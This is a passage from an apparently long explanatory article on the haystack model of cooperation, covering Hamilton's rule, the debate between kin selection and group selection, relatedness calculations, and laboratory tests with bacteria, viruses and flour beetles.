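Besides its simulations, the 2024 study included an experiment in which members of two horticultural groups in Papua New Guinea, the Perepka and the Ngenika, played a one-round version of the game. The groups lived about 30 kilometres apart and remembered no hostilities between them. Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for an informal labourer. Players knew which group their partner came from but not who they were. Before learning the first player's gift, the second player stated a response to every possible amount.

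First players gave more to members of their own group than to outsiders. Second players tended to return more than they received from a member of their own group and less than they received from an outsider. Of the three kinds of simulation, only the one that combined repeated interaction with group competition regularly produced this pattern. The match supports the combined explanation over either mechanism alone, but it cannot establish how the behaviour arose. People could also learn from the customs of their own society to treat outsiders differently, and the experiment did not separate inherited tendencies from learned ones.

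## Is the haystack effect group selection or kin selection?

Maynard Smith's 1964 article introduced both the haystack model and the term "kin selection". He coined the term for natural selection in which relatives interact (Kay, Keller and Lehmann, 2020, *The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery*). He used the haystack model to examine group selection, which he treated as a separate process. But the mice in a haystack all descend from a few founders, so many of them are relatives, and biologists have argued ever since about whether the two processes are different.

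### Hamilton's rule

W. D. Hamilton showed in 1963 and 1964 that a gene for helping can spread even if helpers have fewer offspring as a result, provided that enough of the help goes to others who carry the gene. His rule is that helping spreads when

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Bergstrom defines r as the chance that one of them carries a rare gene if the other does. Without inbreeding, r is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. The Brains Blog's *Relatedness and altruism* retells a disputed story that J. B. S. Haldane worked this out in a London pub and offered to lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Either sacrifice would save, on average, as many copies of a rare gene as it destroyed.

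Kay and colleagues describe relatedness (r) as a measure of how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's gene. Two founders drawn at random from the common pool therefore have an average relatedness of zero, although both may happen to be cooperators. In a population of asexual cooperators and defectors, r is the average fraction of cooperators among a cooperator's companions minus the average fraction among a defector's.

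### How the descendants of strangers become relatives

Suppose that four unrelated asexual mice colonize a haystack and each has ten offspring. Each young mouse then has nine siblings among its 39 companions, so relatedness has risen from zero to 0.23 in one generation. If all four families keep growing equally, relatedness approaches 0.25.

Unequal family sizes raise relatedness within a haystack further. If the four founders happen to have 20, 10, 10 and no offspring, the probability that two members of the stack share a founder is 0.36. A family that has died out cannot return before dispersal, so these chance losses accumulate. Dispersal then mixes the families in the common pool, and random founding brings relatedness back to zero.

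Hamilton's rule also explains why strong altruism can need a second generation. In the earlier example of random pairs with b = 4 and c = 1, relatedness is zero among the founders, so cooperators become less common. By the next generation, most cooperators live with other cooperators, so relatedness is 0.71 and rb is well above the cost of 1.

### Taylor and Wilson's calculation

Taylor and Wilson calculated relatedness for sexual mice in stacks that each start with one mated female. They assumed an infinite population, random mating inside each stack until the last generation, and a gene whose two copies contribute equally to the tendency to help. They also assumed that mice help one another only in the generation that disperses, so b and c measure changes in a mouse's chance of founding a new stack, and the calculation doesn't have to include effects of earlier help on the stack's growth.

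The calculation follows two probabilities. Let f be the probability that a mouse's two copies of a gene descend from the same ancestral copy, and let g be the corresponding probability for one copy taken from each of two mice in the stack. If N is the number of breeding mice in generation t, then

f(t + 1) = g(t)

g(t + 1) = [1 + f(t)]/(2N) + (1 − 1/N) g(t).

The first term in the second equation covers pairs of gene copies from the same parent, which occur with probability 1/N. Half of these pairs are copies of the same parental gene, and the others match with probability f. The second term covers pairs from different parents. Relatedness at dispersal is 2g/(1 + f).

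Taylor and Wilson ran these equations until f and g stopped changing from one cycle to the next. When the stacks last one generation, they found r = 1/(2 − m), where m is the probability that a female mates in her own stack. If no females do, r is the usual 1/2 for siblings. If half of them do, r rises to 2/3, and helping spreads when b is more than 1.5 times c.

The next table gives their results for stacks that stay the same size after the first generation, with no mating at home before dispersal. The benefit needed is c/r.

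| Generations in the stack (T) | Relatedness with 20 members | Benefit needed | Relatedness with 50 members | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00c | 0.50 | 2.00c |
| 10 | 0.66 | 1.52c | 0.58 | 1.72c |
| 20 | 0.77 | 1.30c | 0.64 | 1.56c |
| 40 | 0.88 | 1.14c | 0.74 | 1.35c |
| 80 | 0.96 | 1.04c | 0.85 | 1.18c |

Relatedness rises because the founding pair bring four copies of each gene into the stack, and chance gradually removes some of them. If the stack is small and lasts long enough, all its members will carry copies of just one of the original four.

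In a growing stack, this process almost stops once the population is large, because random differences between families then average out. Taylor and Wilson found that for any T between 30 and 50, relatedness stays near 0.56 in stacks that triple each generation and near 0.54 in stacks that grow fivefold. Staying together longer therefore barely raises relatedness unless something keeps the group small. Taylor and Wilson expected relatedness to rise with T and fall with group size in general, but left the proof as an open problem.

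### High relatedness without cooperation

These results seem to contradict the collapse of cooperation in long-lasting groups. If relatedness approaches 1 in a small stack, Hamilton's rule favours any help with b > c, yet Maynard Smith's timid mice disappear from every mixed stack.

Relatedness measures how alike the members of a group are, so a group of identical defectors is as closely related as a group of identical cooperators. Taylor and Wilson set b and c to zero when they calculated relatedness, so which gene copy takes over a stack depends only on chance. If c is above zero in every generation, defectors are more likely to take over.

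A standard approximation shows how large the bias is. Suppose an asexual group always has 20 members and starts with equal numbers of both types. If cooperating lowers an individual's reproduction by 0.1 per cent, cooperators have a 49.5 per cent chance of eventually taking over the group. The chance falls to 45 per cent if the cost is 1 per cent and to 12 per cent if it is 10 per cent. In a group of 100 with a 10 per cent cost, it is about one in 22,000. Relatedness reaches 1 in every case. Taylor and Wilson therefore say that their figures for small, constant groups describe the effect of selection only if costs and benefits are extremely small.

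Their altruists also avoid most of the losses that a long T usually brings, because they sacrifice no fitness until the last generation. An animal that helped from the start would help when relatedness was lowest, and its descendants would keep losing fitness as the stack filled. A long T should therefore favor help that begins late in a group's life over help that begins early. Taylor and Wilson agree that altruistic genes are more likely to be together in older groups, but add that the value of help may also change with the group's age. An extra offspring born early can leave many descendants if the group has room to grow, but hardly any if it does not.

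### Two calculations of one result

The group-selection condition for T = 1 is a form of Hamilton's rule. Cooperators increase when V/[p(1 − p)] > c/b, and the left-hand side equals an individual's average relatedness to its whole group, including itself. If the benefit goes only to the other members, the same algebra gives rb > c, where r is the individual's average relatedness to them.

For example, in the two groups of 100 in *Unto Others*, an average of 67.7 per cent of a cooperator's companions cooperate, compared with 32.3 per cent of a defector's, so r is 0.354. With b = 5 and c = 1, rb − c is 0.77, which, apart from rounding, is the difference between the average number of offspring of cooperators (12.38) and defectors (11.62). The Price equation split the resulting change in the frequency of cooperators into selection between groups and selection within them.

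This calculation does not require the cooperators in a group to belong to the same family. Frank (2013) points out that "kin selection" originally referred to similarity through a recent common ancestor, and that theorists kept using the term as they generalised the idea. He blames the resulting confusion for "significant misunderstanding and meaningless argument".

Donohue (2003) credits David Queller's work of 1992 with showing that kin selection and group selection are mathematically equivalent, and Hamilton had already connected them in 1975. The issue returned in 2006, when Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published a model that they regarded as group selection and not kin selection. In their model, individuals reproduce one at a time in M groups. A group that reaches N members either splits in two, with probability q, or loses a random member. When a group splits, another group chosen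 at random disappears. Each newborn migrates with probability λ. If both splitting and migration are rare, a single helper's descendants are more likely to take over the population than they would be by chance alone when

b/c > 1 + N/M + λ/q.

If there are 100 groups of up to ten members, and splitting and migration are equally likely, the benefit must be more than 2.1 times the cost.

Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) derived the same result from kin selection theory in *Group selection and kin selection*. Because splitting and migration are so rare, each group consists of one type by the time either happens, much as Maynard Smith's stacks do before dispersal. Lehmann and colleagues therefore calculated two probabilities. The first, that a helper's descendants take over its own group, is affected only by the cost of helping. The second is that groups of helpers then take over the population.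 Relatedness is 1 at this stage, so the benefit counts in full. Kin selection theory can thus account for the cooperators lost while relatedness builds up, if the calculation includes those generations.

They also analysed a life cycle in which all groups reproduce and compete in every generation. The condition is the same, but with λ/q replaced by twice the number of migrants each group receives. With many groups, this condition is the limit on migration found earlier for lasting groups that compete across the whole population.

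### Is one account better?

Equivalent calculations may still differ in how useful they are. West and colleagues argued in 2008 that, over the previous 45 years, kin selection methods had proved easier to work with and to apply to particular species. As Kay and colleagues note, relatedness falls if females mate with several males, groups become larger or more individuals migrate, and it tends to rise if some individuals leave many more offspring than others. Field biologists can therefore predict how a change in an animal's way of life will affect helping, without having to build a new model of its groups. They can also estimate relatedness from genetic data, even when they don't know how much each group contributes to the next generation.

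Kay and colleagues also surveyed the most prominent papers on the evolution of altruism and cooperation. Of 195 papers, 119 contained formal evolutionary models, and altruism could evolve in 89 of those. The stated explanation was relatedness in 46 of the 89 and a different mechanism in the other 43. In all 43, individuals reproduced and interacted locally, so those that helped one another were relatives.

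The survey is good evidence that relatedness is hard to avoid in models of altruism. It is weaker evidence against group selection, because if the two accounts are equivalent, relatives will be present wherever selection between groups favours altruism. The survey also inferred relatedness from each life cycle without measuring how much it affected the outcome. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected that the survey should not have included their model, in which individuals help others with a good reputation. Kay, Keller and Lehmann, in *Reply to Leimar and Hammerstein*, agreed that this strategy's stability does not depend on relatedness.

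Sober and Wilson defend the group account on different grounds, arguing that only it shows causes. Haystacks suit this argument well because the group account refers directly to the dispersal event at which cooperators gain or fail to gain. Cooperators gain in the pool because their groups send out more dispersers. If every group had to send out the same number, cooperators would gain nothing, even if every group consisted of identical relatives. Kin selection theory gives the same answer, but by subtracting the harm that extra offspring do to relatives competing for the same places.

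This advantage is real, but it does not show that selection between groups is a separate cause. The Price equation also gives a between-group selection term when a trait benefits only its bearer and the groups have no effect. D. S. Wilson has since described the theories in less exclusive terms. In *Master Class*, he says that equivalent theories offer "different perspectives on the same causal processes", and complains that the public still thinks kin selection has replaced group selection.

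Kerr and Godfrey-Smith point out that neither description is enough to predict evolution over several cycles. A researcher must also know how often each kind of group forms in every cycle. In a haystack model, the founding rule determines these frequencies for both descriptions.

### Assortment without kinship

Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, try to find what the competing theories have in common. They divide each individual's payoff into the part that comes from its own behaviour and the part that comes from others. The earlier condition for cooperation in groups of n, which compares the average numbers of cooperators among a cooperator's companions (e_C) and a defector's (e_D), then becomes

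[(e_C + 1)/n − e_D/n] b > c.

The term in square brackets replaces relatedness in Hamilton's rule. It compares how much help the two types receive, including the help a cooperator gives itself, regardless of why they receive it.

A thought experiment separates assortment from kinship. Two different genes, A and B, each make a bacterium produce an enzyme that raises its neighbour's fitness but lowers its own. Bacteria with both genes die, and those with neither are defectors. An experimenter always pairs A carriers with B carriers, and defectors with defectors. If the gain in fitness exceeds the loss, both genes spread, although neither ever helps a copy of itself.

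Even suicidal help can evolve in this way. If each cooperator has a probability q of dying to help its partner, it survives with probability 1 − q and receives help with probability q. Its expected payoff is q(1 − q)b, which is highest when q is one half.

Fletcher and Doebeli also distinguish how biologists count fitness from what causes cooperation to evolve. A biologist can count a benefit when it leaves the helper, as Hamilton did, or when it reaches the recipient, but doing both would count it twice. With either method, the biologist will find that the same genes succeed. Fletcher and Doebeli think the important biological question is what brings cooperators and help together.

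They admit that the experiment is artificial, since an experimenter has to arrange every pair. It proves that altruism does not logically require relatedness, but this artificiality limits what it shows about nature. Kay and colleagues consider a more natural possibility, a "green beard" gene that gives its carriers a visible sign and makes them help others who have it. One gene would have to produce the sign, the ability to recognise it and the help, and in models this arrangement is usually unstable. Kay and colleagues knew of no biologically relevant model in which altruism evolves without positive relatedness.

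In haystacks, the two views fit together easily. Assortment is what allows strong altruism to spread, and common descent within each group produces it.

### Must cooperators found groups together?

Bergstrom concluded that haystacks can sustain cooperation only if the lifetime game between founders is not a prisoner's dilemma or if founding is assortative. A critic objected in 2003 that haystack models don't need assortment. If the groups are small enough, random founding gives some of them more altruists than others. The groups with more altruists have more surviving offspring, so altruists can increase in the whole population even while they decline in every group.

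Founders need not choose one another, as the objection says, but variation between random groups is not always enough for cooperators to gain. In the earlier example with T = 1, b = 3 and c = 1, the groups varied at both sizes, but cooperators gained in random pairs and lost in random groups of five. Each cooperator got back more than it gave up only in the pairs, so the game in pairs was not a prisoner's dilemma.

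Part of the disagreement is over whether to count an individual among its own companions. In random groups of n, the fraction of cooperators is on average 1/n higher in a cooperator's group than in a defector's. This difference is the random variation cited in the objection. It disappears if we count only the other members, as Bergstrom does when he calls random founding nonassortative.

When groups last longer, assortment can develop after founding. Bergstrom notes that members of an established group tend to share ancestors, so they no longer meet at random even if their founders did. The game can then be a prisoner's dilemma among the mice alive at any one time but not among the founders, whose payoffs include all their later descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haystack PDs Become Stag Hunts* proves that every prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt between founders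 if groups last enough generations. Mutation or limits on growth can prevent this change. Even in a stag hunt, rare cooperators still die out.

Strong altruism in a haystack therefore requires assortment by the time most of the helping takes place, but not at founding. This is compatible with both Bergstrom's theorem and the objection to it. The exception is a model such as Fontanari and Santos's, where offspring do not simply copy one parent.

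### Where the predictions differ

Most of this dispute is about description. Traulsen and Nowak disagreed with Lehmann and colleagues about what to call a process, but both sides' models gave the same inequality. No experiment on haystacks could settle whether to count a benefit when a helper gives it or when another mouse receives it. One reply to a 2010 attack on Hamilton's theory had 137 signatories, yet biologists had still not reached a definitive consensus by 2019, according to Woodford's *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, the introduction to a collection on the subject.

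Hamilton's rule can give different predictions when biologists simplify it by calculating relatedness from family trees and assuming that selection is weak. In the random pairs with b = 4 and c = 1, the costs and benefits are large compared with the default of two offspring each. Cooperators then increase at T = 2 if they start above a quarter of the population. If b and c are both a thousand times smaller, each founder has almost exactly two offspring, and relatedness in the second generation is only 1/3, because one of each individual's three companions is its sibling. Cooperators lose c in the first generation and gain b/3 − c, or c/3, in the second, so they decline from any starting frequency, although the ratio of benefit to cost has not changed.

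The family-tree calculation is correct for weak selection but wrong for the original pairs, where cooperative families grow so much faster that relatedness reaches 0.71 when half the founders cooperate. Hamilton's rule still works there if relatedness is calculated from the actual composition of the groups in each generation. But this requires the same information as the group-selection calculation, so it loses much of the convenience of using family trees.

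Hamilton's original, simpler rule can still work well outside the conditions that justify it. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports an experiment with evolving robots in which selection was not weak and genes altered one another's effects. The rule still always correctly predicted when altruism would evolve.

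## Has the effect been seen in living populations?

Bacteria allow a direct test, because an experimenter can found hundreds of small groups, let them grow for some hours and mix them again. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, did this with two engineered strains of *Escherichia coli*. The cooperators, called producers, make a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes and switches on a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. Non-producers have the resistance gene but do not make the molecule, so they depend on the producers around them when the antibiotic is present.

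Pure cultures of non-producers grew more slowly in the antibiotic than pure cultures of producers. The non-producers grew faster when the researchers added either the synthetic molecule or liquid from producer cultures, so the benefit came from something the producers released. Chuang and colleagues preferred engineered bacteria because natural strains may already have evolved ways to limit non-producers.

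In the first experiment, each trial had 12 cultures, ranging from no producers to producers only. After 12 to 13 hours in the antibiotic, the non-producers' share had risen in the mixed cultures, except where producers were so rare that the culture barely grew. Cultures that began with more producers became larger, with a correlation of 0.988 over 21 trials. When the researchers pooled the ten mixed cultures, the producers' overall share had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

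The researchers had set these proportions by hand, much as Sober and Wilson did in their example. They then let the proportions vary by chance, diluting a half-and-half mixture so strongly that each of 288 wells received only a few cells. Producers increased their overall share if the average number of founders per well was small enough.

Finally, they repeated the whole cycle, starting with 10 per cent producers and an average of two to three founders per well. The founders first multiplied without the antibiotic. The researchers then diluted each culture a hundredfold into the antibiotic, waited 12 hours, pooled all the wells and founded new groups from the pool. After five rounds, producers made up more than 95 per cent of the population, so the ratio of producers to non-producers had nearly tripled per round on average.

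Wells with only producers probably contributed much of the early gain. With an average of 2.5 founders, random founding would give about seven such wells in the first round, most of them started by a single cell. This agrees with Melbinger and colleagues' finding that variation in founding size helps rare cooperators.

The experiment reproduces every step of the haystack life cycle, and its result depends on timing. Chuang and colleagues note that if the cultures are left until they stop growing, those that began with 20 per cent producers end up about as large as those that began with 80 per cent. The more cooperative groups then contribute no more cells to the pool than the others, and the producers' overall gain disappears.

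### A rise that fades

Becker, Wienand and colleagues (2018), in *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity*, followed this rise and fall within a single cycle, using the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* and its siderophore, pyoverdine. One strain made pyoverdine constantly and grew 3 to 10 per cent more slowly than a strain that made none. When iron was extremely scarce, non-producers could not grow alone. In mixed cultures both strains started growing after about two hours, which suggests that producers had no private access to the pyoverdine.

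The researchers put about 10,000 cells into each of 96 wells. Random samples of that size would have almost the same proportion of producers, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the researchers rolled three dice to set the proportion in each well. The proportions averaged 33 per cent. By the measure of unevenness used earlier, the wells differed about as much as random groups with five founders.

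The researchers pooled samples from every well at intervals. The producers' overall share rose from 33 to about 50 per cent while the cultures were growing, then dropped to about 20 per cent near the end of growth. It then stayed between 20 and 30 per cent for at least a day. Dispersal at the peak would have left producers with a gain of about 17 percentage points, whereas dispersal after growth had stopped would have left them with a loss. The founders, costs and benefits were the same in both cases.

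The rise was temporary because pyoverdine accumulates and its benefit levels off. In these cultures, the growth rate of non-producers increased in proportion to the pyoverdine concentration only up to about one micromole per litre, and the pyoverdine showed no sign of breaking down over 48 hours.

Becker and colleagues note that simpler game-theory models predict that the producers' share will peak at the end of rapid growth, but in their experiment it peaked in the middle. Predictions based only on the costs and benefits of cooperation would therefore put the best time for dispersal too late. Their own model predicted the height of the peak well, but not how sharply the producers' share fell afterwards. They attribute that fall to a change in the cells' metabolism that the model leaves out.

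Becker and colleagues did not repeat the cycle, because many cells would have died if each well had been founded with only a few. A handful of producers cannot release enough pyoverdine in time to survive when iron is so scarce. The basic haystack model omits this disadvantage of small founding groups, which start with very little of the public good. Chuang and colleagues avoided the problem by letting the founders multiply before adding the antibiotic. Becker and colleagues suggest that a similar period of easy growth might make repeated cycles possible in their system.

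### Two ways to gain from repeated cycles

Models can go beyond the point where Becker and colleagues' experiment stops. In *Growth dynamics and the evolution of cooperation in microbial populations*, Frey, Cremer and Melbinger (2012) modelled bacteria in colonies that repeatedly break up and form new ones. In their later article, Melbinger and colleagues used growth rules that had matched Chuang and colleagues' data, and distinguished two ways cooperators can gain.

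The first, group growth, is the temporary rise just described. It can happen even if every colony is mixed, but the colonies must disperse while they are still growing quickly. The second, group fixation, relies on colonies founded only by cooperators, as in Maynard Smith's model. It works when T is long, but only if each colony has very few founders.

The equations give the condition for the first kind of gain to begin. Suppose that cooperators reproduce more slowly than defectors in the same colony by a fraction c, and that a colony of cooperators reproduces 1 + s times as fast as a colony of defectors, apart from this cost. With n founders per colony and a fraction p of cooperators in the population, the initial rate of change is proportional to

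[s/n − c(1 + sp)] p(1 − p).

In the main example, s = 10 and c = 0.1. Rare cooperators then begin to gain if there are fewer than 100 founders per colony. The limit falls to 50 if cooperators are 10 per cent of the population, and to nine if nearly everyone cooperates. Cooperation can therefore rise briefly in groups far too large to produce purely cooperative colonies. The simulations with these values show that whether this rise leads to lasting cooperation depends on when the colonies disperse.

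| Average founders | T | Outcome over many cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | Cooperators take over from any starting frequency |
| 6 | 1.8 | Both types persist in a stable mixture |
| 4 | 5.5 | Cooperators take over if common enough at the start; otherwise both types persist |
| 5 | 20 | Cooperators take over if common enough at the start; otherwise they die out |

As T increases, group growth contributes less and group fixation more, so cooperators' success comes to depend on their starting frequency. Becker and colleagues' wells illustrate group growth, because 10,000 founders would almost never all be producers by chance. In Chuang and colleagues' repeated cycles, groups had so few founders that both mechanisms could contribute.

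### How often to disturb a biofilm

Experiments on *Pseudomonas fluorescens* varied the timing of dispersal. In a tube of still broth, this bacterium forms a biofilm, a mat of cells that floats at the surface. The cooperators, called wrinkly spreaders, overproduce a polymer that holds the mat together and gives its members better access to oxygen, but the polymer slows their growth. Mutation also produces defectors, smooth cells that can live in the mat without contributing to it and weaken it as they multiply.

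Michael Brockhurst, Angus Buckling and Andy Gardner reported in *Cooperation peaks at intermediate disturbance* (2007) that cooperation was most common when disturbances were neither very frequent nor very rare. In these experiments, a disturbance was a mass die-off that hit cooperators and defectors alike. *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms* (Brockhurst, 2007) explains that disturbances that come too often keep the population too sparse to benefit from cooperation, while disturbances that are too rare give defectors time to accumulate. It describes one disturbance every four days as a rate that favours cooperation.

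This looks like the favourable range of T in haystack models, but the tubes in Brockhurst's follow-up experiment never shared a common pool, as groups in those models do. The researcher mixed each tube thoroughly and moved a small sample to fresh broth, so each tube supplied the founders of only one new tube.

| | Haystack model | Biofilm experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new founders | A pool of all groups | The previous tube |
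| Reward for a productive group | A larger share of the pool | No additional tubes |
| Why a break-up can come too soon | Cooperative groups have not yet outgrown the others | Cells are too sparse to benefit from the mat |
| Why it can come too late | Defectors have displaced cooperators in mixed groups | Defectors have accumulated in the mat |

Like T, the interval between disturbances therefore limits how long defectors can spread before the next founding. T also gives cooperative groups time to outgrow the others, but the interval doesn't, because a tube with a better mat doesn't found more tubes. The lower limit on the interval also has a different cause. A mat takes two or three days to develop fully in rich broth, so frequent disturbance would destroy it before its members had gained much.

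Wrinkly cells also do better when they are rare, an advantage that cooperators in the basic model lack. Brockhurst notes that several types evolve when smooth bacteria colonise still broth, and that they persist because each has this advantage. A tube therefore need not end with defectors alone. The experiment supports the general idea that cooperation can do best at an intermediate interval, but it does not test selection between groups that share a pool.

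### How large should a disturbance be?

Brockhurst's follow-up kept the four-day interval but varied the number of survivors, using six sample sizes from about 1,000 to 100 million cells. The experiment started with four separately evolved wrinkly strains. After 16 days, tubes with larger samples contained more smooth cells. Sample size accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation, and differences between the four founding strains for 34 per cent.

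Haystack groups founded at random by even 1,000 individuals would differ far too little from one another to favour cooperators. A sample of that size can still help cooperators by leaving out new mutants. If one cell in 10,000 is a smooth defector, a random sample of 1,000 cells has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, whereas a sample of 100 million would contain about 10,000. Once one cell in 100 is smooth, the smaller sample will almost certainly contain some too, so the disturbance has to come while defectors are still rare.

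Every tube had four days between transfers, but populations started from smaller samples went through more generations. If a full tube holds about a billion cells, a population of 1,000 must double about 20 times to refill it, and a population of 100 million just over three times. So faster-growing defectors had more generations to spread in the tubes started from the smallest samples, yet those tubes had the fewest defectors. The largest samples, however, refilled their tubes sooner and probably spent more of the four days in a mature mat, where smooth cells can exploit the others. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this extra time from that of the removal of mutants.

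The best interval probably also depends on food. Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, transferred a thousandth of each culture every four days, in broth that ranged from an eighth to twice the standard strength. Wrinkly cells made up a larger share of the population in richer broth. In shaken tubes, where no mat can form and the polymer gives no benefit, their growth disadvantage was smaller when food was plentiful. In a haystack model, a smaller disadvantage slows the loss of cooperators, so groups can stay together longer.

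In the same article, Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups didn't compete. They mixed equal numbers of siderophore producers and non-producers of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and left them in isolated wells for three days. Producers did better with more food, but never better than non-producers. Brockhurst and colleagues explain that Griffin, West and Buckling, working with the same system in 2004, had found that producers come out ahead only if populations compete with one another.

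Researchers also use the word "disturbance" for treatments that have little to do with founding new groups. In *Cooperation and competition shape ecological resistance during periodic spatial disturbance*, it means shaking engineered bacteria that must reach a minimum density to grow well. The shaking affected their growth and survival mainly at intermediate frequencies. It moved cells around without reducing each population to a few founders, so an intermediate optimum or minimum in such an experiment provides little evidence about T.

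*Time of first contact determines cooperator success in a three-member microbial consortium* (2025) reports an experiment on a different kind of timing. Cooperators on a plate had to grow towards each other before they could exchange benefits, and the longer they took to meet, the worse they did against cheats. As with pyoverdine, the benefit took time to develop, and a model with a fixed payoff in every generation would leave out that delay.

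### Viruses and flour beetles

Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested the effect of migration between lasting groups in *Local migration promotes competitive restraint in a host–pathogen 'tragedy of the commons'* (2006). They grew the virus T4 and its host, *E. coli*, in a large network of small wells. "Rapacious" viruses displaced "prudent" ones when the two shared a well, but prudent viruses were more productive in wells without rapacious ones. This restraint is close to what Wynne-Edwards had in mind.

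Prudent viruses dominated when migrants could reach only nearby wells, whereas rapacious viruses evolved when migrants could go anywhere. This fits the earlier conclusion that unrestricted migration exposes cooperative groups to defectors. Complete mixing sustained cooperation in Chuang and colleagues' experiment because a few cells founded every new group, but in the virus experiment migrants could enter wells where other viruses already lived.

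Michael Wade selected whole groups in *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976). He kept many small populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment, he took the founders of the next set of populations from those with the most adults, and in another, from those with the fewest. In a control treatment without selection among groups, the average population fell from more than 200 adults to about 50 over nine rounds. Wade attributed this decline to selection within groups.

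The selected populations responded within three or four rounds and sometimes differed from the controls by more than 200 per cent. This is strong evidence that groups can differ in ways their descendants inherit, and that selection among groups can act quickly even while selection within them continues. The treatment that favoured small populations shows that selection among groups can make the groups less productive.

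Wade's design was more favourable to group selection than a haystack model. He chose which groups reproduced, and he founded each new population with beetles from a single parent population instead of a common pool. New groups therefore resembled the successful groups they came from, which does not happen in a haystack model. He also selected on the number of adults, which depends on many aspects of a beetle's life, rather than on a single cooperative act that reduces the actor's fitness by a known amount.

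### Measuring the effect outside the laboratory

Natural groups rarely have edges as clear as those of a well or a tube. *How to measure group selection in real-world populations* proposes a method that does not need clear edges, and tests it on the simulated biofilm mentioned earlier. The simulation starts with 150 cooperators and 150 defectors scattered over a square, and each cooperator benefits only the cells around it. The cooperators' overall share falls for about six generations, then rises to a peak at generation 14. Dispersing and mixing the cells every 14 generations sustains cooperation.

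To apply the method, a biologist divides the area into squares of equal size and calculates the share of cooperators in each. The average of these figures, with every square counted equally, is the local share. The global share is the fraction of cooperators among all cells. If N is the number of cells in a square and x is its fraction of cooperators, then

global share − local share = Cov(N, x) / (average N).

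The gap is positive when squares with more cooperators also hold more cells. For example, if two squares start with six cells each, the first might have two cooperators and the second four. Later the first has four cooperators among 13 cells, and the second has 16 among 26. The cooperators' share has fallen in both squares, taking the average local share from 50 to 46 per cent, but their global share has risen from 50 to 51 per cent.

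The squares must not be centred on individual cells, because crowded places would then count more often and the gap would disappear. In the simulation, the gap was largest when the size of the squares roughly matched the distance over which cells shared the benefit. A biologist could therefore estimate which cells affect one another by trying several sizes on the same image. When the benefit reached every cell in the simulation, there was no gap and cooperation declined steadily.

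A series of measurements would also show when the global share peaks, and the biologist could compare that with when the cells naturally disperse. If dispersal usually comes long after the peak, as it would have at the end of growth in Becker and colleagues' wells, this temporary gain cannot explain why cooperation persists.

The gap alone does not prove that cooperation caused the extra growth. If cooperators settled where food was plentiful, squares with more cooperators would hold more cells even if no cell helped another. A trait that benefits only its bearer can also create a gap, which is why the method requires the local share to fall. A convincing field study would need a further check, such as adding the public good to see whether groups with few cooperators catch up.

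One measurement also does not predict the next cycle. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* points out that the costs, benefits and relatedness in Hamilton's rule change with the state of the population. They are constant only if fitness rises linearly with the fraction of cooperators, which is rarely true of microbes. The benefit of pyoverdine, for example, levels off.

### Do natural life cycles meet the conditions?

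The bacterial experiments show that cooperators can spread when researchers impose the cycle. It is much harder to show that a natural population has few enough founders, disperses at the right time and sends more dispersers from its more cooperative groups.

Some of these conditions occur in nature. Melbinger and colleagues cite studies in which *P. aeruginosa* regularly disperses and forms new colonies, which typically start small. Brockhurst notes that infections often start from one or a few cells, and that the immune system and antibiotics can later reduce the population again. An infection started by one cell contains a single type until a mutant appears, so cooperation can persist there for some time. In the myxoma virus in Australian rabbits, described earlier, a group's output depended on its restraint, but mosquitoes carried the virus from rabbit to rabbit without first mixing it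 in a common pool.

Other parts of the cycle are less realistic. Colonies seldom all break up at once, and their members may join established colonies as migrants instead of founding new ones. Melbinger and colleagues describe simultaneous, complete mixing as a simplification, as does the simulated biofilm paper.

Dividing a population into patches is also not enough to sustain cooperation. Dumas and Kümmerli, in *Cost of cooperation rules selection for cheats in bacterial metapopulations*, found that cheats evolved readily in patchy populations of *P. aeruginosa* when iron was scarce everywhere. In van Tatenhove-Pel, de Groot and colleagues' *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities* (2021), bacteria that feed one another grew in droplets with different numbers of founders. The outcome depended on how often the right partners landed in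 the same droplet and how well cheats could grow without those partners. Many natural cheats can probably grow a little by themselves, which reduces the advantage of cooperative groups.

Natural groups also contain other species. O'Brien, Hesse and colleagues (2018) found that relatedness within a species had no effect on public-goods cooperation in a complex community. In the experiments of Chuang and Becker, each well held only two strains of one species, and a single shared public good controlled how fast the whole group grew.
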